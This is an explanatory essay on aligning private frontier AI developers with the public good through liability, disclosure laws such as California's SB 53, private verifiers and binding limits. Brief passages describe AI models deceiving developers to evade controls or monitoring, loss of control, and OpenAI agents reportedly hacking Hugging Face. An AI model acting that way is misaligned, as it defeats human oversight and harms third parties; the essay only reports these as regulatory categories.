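# Can regulation, transparency and researcher access align private AI developers with the public good?

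## Why a developer's interests and the public's come apart

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best-known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are commercial companies that mostly decide for themselves when a new model is ready for release. The European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws with transparency requirements, but it is too early to assess in detail how these laws will affect developers' practices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international panel of experts.

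The case for such laws rests on the claim that incentives would lead even a competent, well-meaning company, left alone, to take more risk than the public would choose. There are three reasons to expect this: the developer bears only part of the harm from an accident, outsiders cannot see how safe its model is, and its customers can go to a rival if it waits. Economists had described all three in other industries long before AI.

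### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is an uncompensated cost or benefit to others from someone's action. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an International Monetary Fund primer, gives the standard example of a polluting factory. The owner pays for wages and fuel but not for the neighbours' medical bills, so production costs the owner less than it costs society, and the factory produces too much. Externalities can also be benefits. A company that funds research cannot charge everyone who later learns from it, so companies do less research than would be worthwhile for society.

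In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the idea to AI. In one of their examples, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a 27-dollar rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. The rise applied whether or not a household used AI. In another, a developer releases a model that makes hacking easier, and the losses fall mainly on the victims and on the institutions that must harden their systems. The most severe examples are catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon or humans losing control of an AI system. Here Faivre and Cen conclude that companies collect the gains from frontier development but leave catastrophic risk out of their decisions about release.

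A developer's interests are closer to the public's when harms are small, because courts can already order the company to pay damages. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance covers most of the liability now arising from small AI accidents, but catastrophic risks are "another story". Developers also tend not to pay for harm that is spread over many people, slow to appear or hard to trace, because few victims can show who caused it.

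Safety from a large accident is also a public good in the economic sense. Economists use the term for something that everyone can enjoy without using it up and that no one can be excluded from, whereas in ordinary speech it means the general interest. Helbling's example is clean air. A developer that holds back a dangerous model protects everyone, including people who have never heard of the company, but it cannot charge them for that protection. Markets tend to undersupply such goods even when nearly everyone wants them.

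The people a frontier model puts at risk would struggle to pay its developer to wait. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase described how bargains like this can correct an externality. In Helbling's example, a landlord pays a polluter to cut its smoke, and both gain because the landlord can then charge higher rents. The bargain needs clear property rights, low negotiating costs and two sides that know the same facts. With a frontier model, the people at risk may number in the billions, nobody has settled whether they have a right to safety or the developer has a right to release, and they could not check whether the developer had done what they paid for.

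An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer's calculation can differ from the public's. Suppose a developer could delay a model by two months for further safety work, which would cut the chance of a 100-billion-dollar accident from 1.0 percent to 0.4 percent. The delay would cost the developer 300 million dollars in profit. Assume this equals the value users lose by going without the model, so that the 300 million, counted once, is the whole cost of the delay to society. If the accident happened, the developer would lose 5 billion dollars in business.

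| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by waiting (0.6 percent of the line above) | $600 million | $30 million |
| Cost of waiting | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result of waiting | gain of $300 million | loss of $270 million |

The delay is worthwhile for society as a whole, but the developer releases at once. No one in the example acts irrationally or breaks the law. Waiting is worthwhile for a decision-maker only when the reduction in the probability of an accident, multiplied by the loss the decision-maker would bear, exceeds the cost of waiting. With these figures, the break-even loss is 50 billion dollars, or half the total damage. The developer expects to bear only a twentieth of the damage, so the delay does not make commercial sense for it.

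The example may understate the cost of delay, because people usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and the developer's profits don't include that extra value. If the total cost to users and the developer reached 600 million dollars, waiting would no longer be justified. This is a serious concern with a technology that may speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing down, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

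An accident might be bad enough to hurt the people who caused it, a case that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models formally. Self-preservation then gives a developer some reason to be careful, but its own losses are still only part of the total.

In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed correcting externalities by taxing polluters by the amount of harm they do to others, so that they bear its cost. Setting such a tax requires a way to measure the harm. Meters provide a usable measure for electricity and water, and Faivre and Cen think taxes are promising there. For catastrophic risk, they regard both the probability and the expected harm as speculative. A tax office would need real values for the 1.0 and 0.4 percent in the example, which nobody has.

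### What outsiders cannot see

Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows more about it than the other. The classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car gets worse, offers fall further, and in the extreme case trade stops. In *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, Akerlof (2003) recalls that two journals rejected the paper as trivial, and that referees at a third raised the better objection that traders easily sort and sell eggs of different grades. They can do this because someone has inspected the eggs and shoppers can read the grade, whereas frontier models have no comparable standard grade.

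The developer knows what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this stays private, some of it for legitimate reasons such as security. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts this with cars and medical devices, which a researcher or regulator can buy, take apart and test with the help of published science. No university can rebuild a frontier model to see how it works, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Hadfield concludes that governments know largely what the companies have chosen to tell them, and she proposes a confidential national registry of frontier models as a first step.

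Developers can share only what they know, so any registry would have gaps. They cannot always predict what a model will do once trained, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial market to test how much hidden quality matters to people who use AI. Over ten rounds of a task such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score. The researchers varied the share of lemons and whether participants saw neither score, accuracy alone, or, in one benchmark condition, both.

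Without information about the AI systems, people used them too little when bad systems, or "lemons", were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little from experience. Seeing only the accuracy score improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons. Participants with full information, who saw both scores, avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they could have by always delegating.

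The experiment is good evidence that even partial disclosure helps buyers, but it concerns quality that buyers care about, and much of what makes a frontier model dangerous doesn't matter to them. A company choosing a model to draft its contracts wants accurate contracts. It might buy the model even if it knew the model would help a stranger design a pathogen, because that makes no difference to the contracts. So even if customers were better informed, nobody would take most of the 100 billion dollars in the example into account. Better information may be more valuable to those who can act for third parties, such as regulators, courts, insurers and journalists.

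### What waiting costs when rivals do not wait

Adding a competitor to the example makes waiting more expensive for the developer. Customers who would have bought the delayed model buy the rival's instead, and some of them stay with the rival. The developer then loses more than society does, because customers who switch lose little and most of the developer's missing profit goes to the rival. The delay may also improve safety less, because the rival's model could cause the accident if it is just as dangerous.

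Competition would remain a problem even if the developer were liable for the full 100 billion dollars of harm. Waiting would then be worth 600 million dollars to it, but it would still release at once if waiting would cost it more than that in profit, including profit from customers lost to rivals. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each participant acts sensibly given what it expects the others to do, but all of them end up with more risk than they wanted.

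The leading companies are close enough together for this to matter. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between what a model does and what its makers intend). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong). If the gaps are that small, the two months in the example could use up most of a company's lead.

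The same announcement shows that a company under competitive pressure can sometimes wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. But he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in the same essay, and he wants legislation, which suggests he does not think a good example is enough.

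Other sources support a cautious version of the claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can lead developers to release systems earlier and test them less, but adds that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. The evidence from expert opinion is suggestive at best. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 specialists on 24 kinds of risk. The specialists lowered their estimates for every risk when asked to imagine that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective precautions, but they still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for each. The study interprets this as consistent with competitive pressure discouraging those responsible from taking precautions, but it is equally consistent with the specialists believing that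 the precautions do not work very well.

### The tools, and the views about them

Part of the remedy is better technical methods, since researchers still can't reliably test and control these models. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Four kinds of rules aim to strengthen those incentives.

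Disclosure rules, which legally require developers to publish information or report it to an authority, are meant to narrow the information gap. Audits and researcher access address the same gap where a developer's own word is not enough. Audits let outside organisations check the developer's claims, and researcher access lets independent researchers study its systems or data. Liability is meant to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Binding limits are meant to remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting by applying the same rule to all competing developers at once.

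Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, a company pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. In the example, victims suing for negligence would have to show that releasing two months early was unreasonable, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability they would not have to show this, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Under either rule, a company that does not have 100 billion dollars cannot pay that much in damages.

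A rule aimed at the wrong gap can be expensive and achieve little. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) call this regulatory mismatch in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Their example is the proposal to prevent biological attacks by restricting language models, when controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more. Models have advanced considerably since 2024, and the comparison might be different today. It is still sensible to ask, as they do, whether full compliance with a rule would reduce the harm.

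People who accept most of this economics still disagree about which tool to rely on most. Some favor markets and private oversight, because customers and insurers have their own reasons to demand reliable systems and private inspectors can check them. Much then depends on whether auditors report truthfully when the companies they check are paying them. Others would start with disclosure, which costs comparatively little and leaves technical choices to the developer, but this works only if publishing information changes what companies do and not just how much they publish. A third group distrusts companies' accounts of themselves and wants outsiders to be able to inspect them, which in practice depends on whether a legal right of access gets researchers what they need.

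Supporters of liability would let developers decide whether to release a system but make them pay for the harm a bad decision causes. Other hazardous industries have worked under such rules for decades, so researchers can study whether liability made them safer. Those who want common binding limits reply that a developer that is careful alone will lose out to its competitors, regardless of what it discloses or might later owe in damages. Their proposal requires the most from government, which would have to set the limits, and it can work only if regulators know enough to set them well and stay independent of the companies they regulate.

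## The view that markets and private oversight can do most of the work

A business that puts an AI model in front of its customers suffers when the model gets things wrong, so it has a reason to pay more for a reliable one. People who would leave most of AI safety to markets start from this point. A frontier developer sells to the same businesses month after month, so after a public failure it can lose future contracts as well as current ones, long before a regulator or a court gets involved. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the argument briefly as "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

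Customers can apply this pressure without understanding how a model works. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, an accuracy score was enough to help the buyers. A private inspector could supply such scores, and companies with good models would have a reason to pay for them.

Supporters also argue that private bodies learn faster than government agencies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of several laws and bills that use a technical threshold to identify the most dangerous models. Developers then found that extra training after the main training run could produce large gains, which led to what the industry calls reasoning models. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, even though the models were plainly at the frontier. A private inspector could in principle have updated its tests within weeks,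 whereas a legislature would have had to amend a statute.

### How far profit alone would go

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to work out how much safety companies would pay for if they cared only about profit. One provider sells access to a language model, and two or more client firms use it and compete with one another. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. The companies move in this order:

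1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each client firm negotiates with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The client firms decide how much to produce, and they compete for customers.

At each step the companies anticipate what will happen later, so Tsoy solves the last step first and works backwards. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. A client firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

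a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the client's own safety training and *n* is the provider's, with *n* = 1 meaning that the provider has added none. The cost would be *a* with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost when nobody adds safety training. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training helps less with a client's particular task, and β sets how quickly more training reduces accidents.

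An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking bookings from its rivals. Those bookings are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in a firm's own costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much to that firm as to the industry, where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If β is 1, each firm then aims for roughly 50 percent more safety training than the firms would choose if they acted together.

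That result only partly supports the market view. The level that maximises industry profit is a low standard because it ignores what consumers gain from cheaper services. When those gains are included, the same five firms invest slightly less than the best level, and they exceed it only if competition is more intense. This comparison still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety training, because firms with thin profit margins have less to gain from improving their product.

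The provider has weaker incentives. In the main version of the model, it loses no reputation and owes no damages when a client's chatbot misbehaves. It benefits from safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model, and it has to bargain over the fee, so it collects only part of what its work is worth to them. Suppose clients pay by subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power. The provider pays the whole cost of extra safety training and receives half the benefit. If ρ is 0.5 and the clients are still adding training of their own, the provider does a quarter as much safety training as would be best for the industry. The clients would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately.

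As long as clients add their own training, they bring the product up to the same level of safety whatever the provider does. A less diligent provider therefore makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the product less safe. Clients add nothing above that level, so any further safety has to come from the provider.

Tsoy also tests minimum standards. A standard for the clients' finished products changes nothing if it is below the level they already choose. A higher one makes them invest more and never leads the provider to invest less. A minimum for the provider's model never reduces total safety. A moderate one can raise the industry's profits, because it makes the provider do work that the clients wanted but had no way to buy together. Very strict standards can make the technology unprofitable, so that clients stop using it or the provider leaves the market. These results assume perfect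 enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to matter. An enforced rule therefore has a role even in a model where the market does fairly well.

Tsoy analyzes everyday errors but not catastrophes, which is a serious limitation for any argument about frontier AI. Every incentive in the model starts from a cost to the client firms, whereas a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

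The model also has no release date, so a provider cannot lose customers by spending more time on safety. In an extension with several providers, Tsoy finds that competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. This result is reassuring about price competition, but it does not cover a race to release first.

### Buying oversight from private bodies

Supporters of private oversight want it to cover the harms that customers ignore. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the registry of frontier models, calls her version "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' August 2026 essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how it would work. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators to pursue them. AI developers would have to pay one of these regulators for oversight, and the government would hold the regulators to account for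 the results. The regulators would compete for business, so one that finds a cheaper or better way to check a model should gain clients. American bills usually call such bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

The scheme is attractive because officials would judge results and leave the technical methods to specialists. Judging results is easier when bad ones are common. With the odds from the earlier example, a lax regulator's client would avoid a catastrophe 99 times in 100, and a strict regulator's client 99.6 times in 100. The government could go years without seeing a difference between the two. It would have to examine the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

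Under Ball's proposal, a developer could choose oversight by a private body that the government had authorised, and the body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims, in which injured people sue for damages, when its customers misused its models, but not from claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball wants the government to authorise several such bodies, because nobody yet knows which way of overseeing AI works best and competition would test different methods. The bodies would oversee the whole company, including its internal practices, so a new kind of model would not fall outside the rules. They could also pass safety information between developers who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

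The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much safety this exchange could provide. Suppose that after an accident, courts would make the developer pay 10 billion dollars in damages, all of it for customer misuse, in addition to the 5 billion dollars in lost business. Suppose also that a private body would certify the developer only if it waited two months, and that certification would remove the damages completely.

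| | Release at once without certification | Wait two months and get certified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1.0 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Expected loss of business | $50 million | $20 million |
| Expected damages | $100 million | none |
| Profit lost by waiting | none | $300 million |
| Total expected cost | $150 million | $320 million |

The developer turns the offer down. It would accept precautions costing up to 130 million dollars in return for this protection, whereas society would gain from any equally effective precaution costing less than 600 million. The two columns become equal if the damages rise to 27 billion dollars. Without the offer, damages would have to reach 45 billion dollars before the developer chose to wait. The exchange can therefore make a developer more cautious than the same liability would alone, but it is worth little to a developer that doesn't expect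 to lose large lawsuits.

The drawback is that victims of misuse lose a claim against the developer. The public may still be better off if certification prevents accidents that damages would only have compensated. If certification is lenient, the developer has one less reason to be careful and the public gets nothing in return. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them, which gives those bodies a financial reason to be lenient.

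### What legislatures have done with the idea

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned private governance into model legislation and backed a California bill, SB 813. According to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held a private body's certification when the injury occurred. The injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. This was weaker than the protection from liability that Ball proposed, but it would have made negligence claims harder to win.

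SB 813 became law after the AI Frontiers essay reported that it had failed. The California Senate gave an amended version its final approval on 30 August 2026, by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can offer the audit as evidence and still lose.

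The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may take payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

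California has therefore set up a system for private oversight but given developers little legal reason to use it. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or to have evidence ready in case of a lawsuit. Illinois instead requires major frontier developers to have independent audits every year, under a law its governor signed in July 2026.

Connecticut's approach is closer to the original exchange. The governor signed SB 5, a long bill covering many uses of AI, on 29 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. One section creates a pilot programme for private verification. In an analysis written before the signing, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the aim as testing whether outside verifiers can ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five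 verifiers. According to AI Frontiers, certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely. The pilot could provide the first evidence on whether partial legal protection is enough to make companies volunteer. Its results may not apply to frontier developers, though, because checking compliance with state law is a much narrower task than assessing the risk of a catastrophe.

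The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to Hadfield's design because it would require the largest developers to pay for oversight. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The strictest duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers that have had more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and spent at least 10 billion dollars on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a federally licensed IVO and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold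 back an unwelcome report.

An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified proved to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. It would keep the licence if it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This would give the IVO a reason to document problems, which would partly offset its interest in pleasing the company that pays it.

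The bill counts protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. In principle, this test adds a comparison that a developer's own calculation leaves out, but the IVO, like a tax office, would lack reliable probabilities for making it. Much would depend on the methods IVOs proposed in their licence applications, and on whether officials could tell a good method from a bad one.

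*Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a bill under which an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only if the Secretary made a new finding. Developers that violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The summary includes no protection from lawsuits for developers in return for verification.

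In this scheme, the choice of verifier and the design of the tests would be private. The government would impose the duty to submit to verification and provide the licence and the power to stop a model. Some supporters of private oversight may think this is the right division of labour, but it depends far more on government than Ball's voluntary exchange does, and more still than relying on customers would.

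### Promises that companies can take back

If reputation could replace much of this law, companies would suffer for abandoning public promises about safety, so they would tend to keep them. Anthropic is a good test case because it has built its name on caution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, a new version withdrew the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

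Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures without outside help. It replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals.

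These reasons are plausible, but they weaken the view that reputation is enough. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic gave up its pledge because a pause that competitors did not join looked expensive and ineffective. Supporters of private oversight can fairly answer that this was self-regulation, and that the company did not need a licensed verifier's approval to change its policy. They can also point to the training delay that Anthropic announced in November. However, the company chose the timing and length itself, so outsiders have little basis for predicting what it will do next.

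The White House has since asked the industry for new promises. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. Basu reports that it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

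The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" for an independent board committee to review its compliance.

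The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They leave open what the auditor may see and whether the public will learn the findings, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The commitments also cover how companies check their models, not how quickly they release them. A signatory that decided it could no longer keep the commitments could drop them without breaking any law, as Anthropic dropped its own in February.

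## The view that disclosure should come first

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was only its own policy. Some states now require the largest developers to publish such policies and fine those that break them. California was first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since followed.

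Supporters of these laws want to start with disclosure so that the government can find out which precautions developers should take. They do not claim to know this yet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom convened, called this approach "trust but verify". Newsom had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), that bill would have prohibited some releases, required audits and created a regulatory board.

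### Learning before making rules

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that does not work, but delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes trusting developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies would check the claims, and lawmakers could draw on more evidence when writing later rules. Some contributors now have a stake in the outcome. One has moved to the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and another to Anthropic.

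An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to require disclosure first. Suppose lawmakers can require one of two safety tests for the next five years. Only one test works, and it would prevent 600 million dollars of expected harm a year, but lawmakers cannot tell which one it is. If they choose now, they have an even chance of being right, so the expected benefit is 1.5 billion dollars. If they spend the first year collecting disclosures that show which test works, they get four years of benefit, worth 2.4 billion dollars. Even imperfect disclosures would justify the wait if they raised the chance of choosing correctly from 50 percent to more than 62.5 percent.

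Waiting is no longer the better choice if lawmakers can easily correct a mistake. If they chose a test now, learned just as much in the first year and could then switch to the right one, they would expect 2.7 billion dollars, which is better than waiting. The case for disclosure first therefore depends on early rules being hard to change and on the disclosures being informative. Ball's example of technical thresholds that new training methods soon made outdated supports the claim about early rules. How informative the disclosures are depends on what the laws require companies to reveal.

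In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. OpenAI has also endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company might endorse a law because it is workable or because it demands little, so the endorsement is weak evidence either way.

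### Who would act on the information

Customers could compare developers' reports and avoid models with poor safeguards. But the state laws require written summaries, not the kind of common score that helped buyers in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. Customers also have little reason to care about harm to strangers.

Investors could charge more for capital when a company reveals serious risks. Lawyers at Akerman, an American firm, compare the Illinois law to federal securities law because it makes the company disclose and leaves the public, rather than the state, to judge whether a model is good or bad. But investors mostly care about the company's own losses. In the example from the first section, those were 5 billion dollars out of 100 billion, so even well-informed investors would press for much less caution than the public would want.

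Employees can see what a company actually does. A safety researcher who thinks a launch is rushed may have only an opinion to offer her managers, but if the published framework promises a test that nobody has run, she can point to a definite breach.

Courts can hold a company to the commitments it publishes. SB 53 lets the state attorney general sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Accident victims might also cite the framework in a negligence case as evidence of what the company considered reasonable care, although SB 53 does not require a court to accept that argument.

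Regulators can compare developers and notice patterns that no single company would see. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators can act for people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so they are the most important audience for disclosures about catastrophic risk. But they are slow, because what they learn may change nothing until a legislature or agency turns it into a rule.

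### What SB 53 requires

The act, archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the act avoids part of the problem Ball found in other thresholds. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

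Under SB 53, only large developers have to publish a safety framework, and only they can be fined. A start-up that trained a frontier model before earning much revenue would have to report incidents but would face no fine under the act if it didn't. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or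 user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Each large developer must describe how it handles ten matters. They include:

- the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, and the safeguards it then applies
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model
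- the risks from models that it uses internally.

The developer decides what to promise on each point but must then comply with the framework. It can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February would be lawful under this clause if the company explained it publicly.

When a covered developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements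 about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

Developers don't have to publish a release report for a model they use only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The leading companies run internal systems more capable than any they sell, so officials may learn more from these summaries than from the public reports.

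### When a developer must report an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

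Deception is the only category of reportable incident that covers a near miss. A developer would not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. It would probably not have to report a model that escaped and did 200 million dollars of damage to another company's systems, unless the model had also injured someone or deceived its developer. The narrow wording has already had an effect. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold.

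A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can submit reports too.

The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary that combines the information and removes the names. The summary may help lawmakers spot a trend, but it gives customers and investors almost no way to compare companies.

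### Protection for employees who report a danger

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a danger, or using contracts to keep them quiet. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

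An employee who sues over her dismissal must show that her disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers receive the reports every quarter, except anyone accused in a report.

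These protections are strong, but they cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out many engineers who might notice a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

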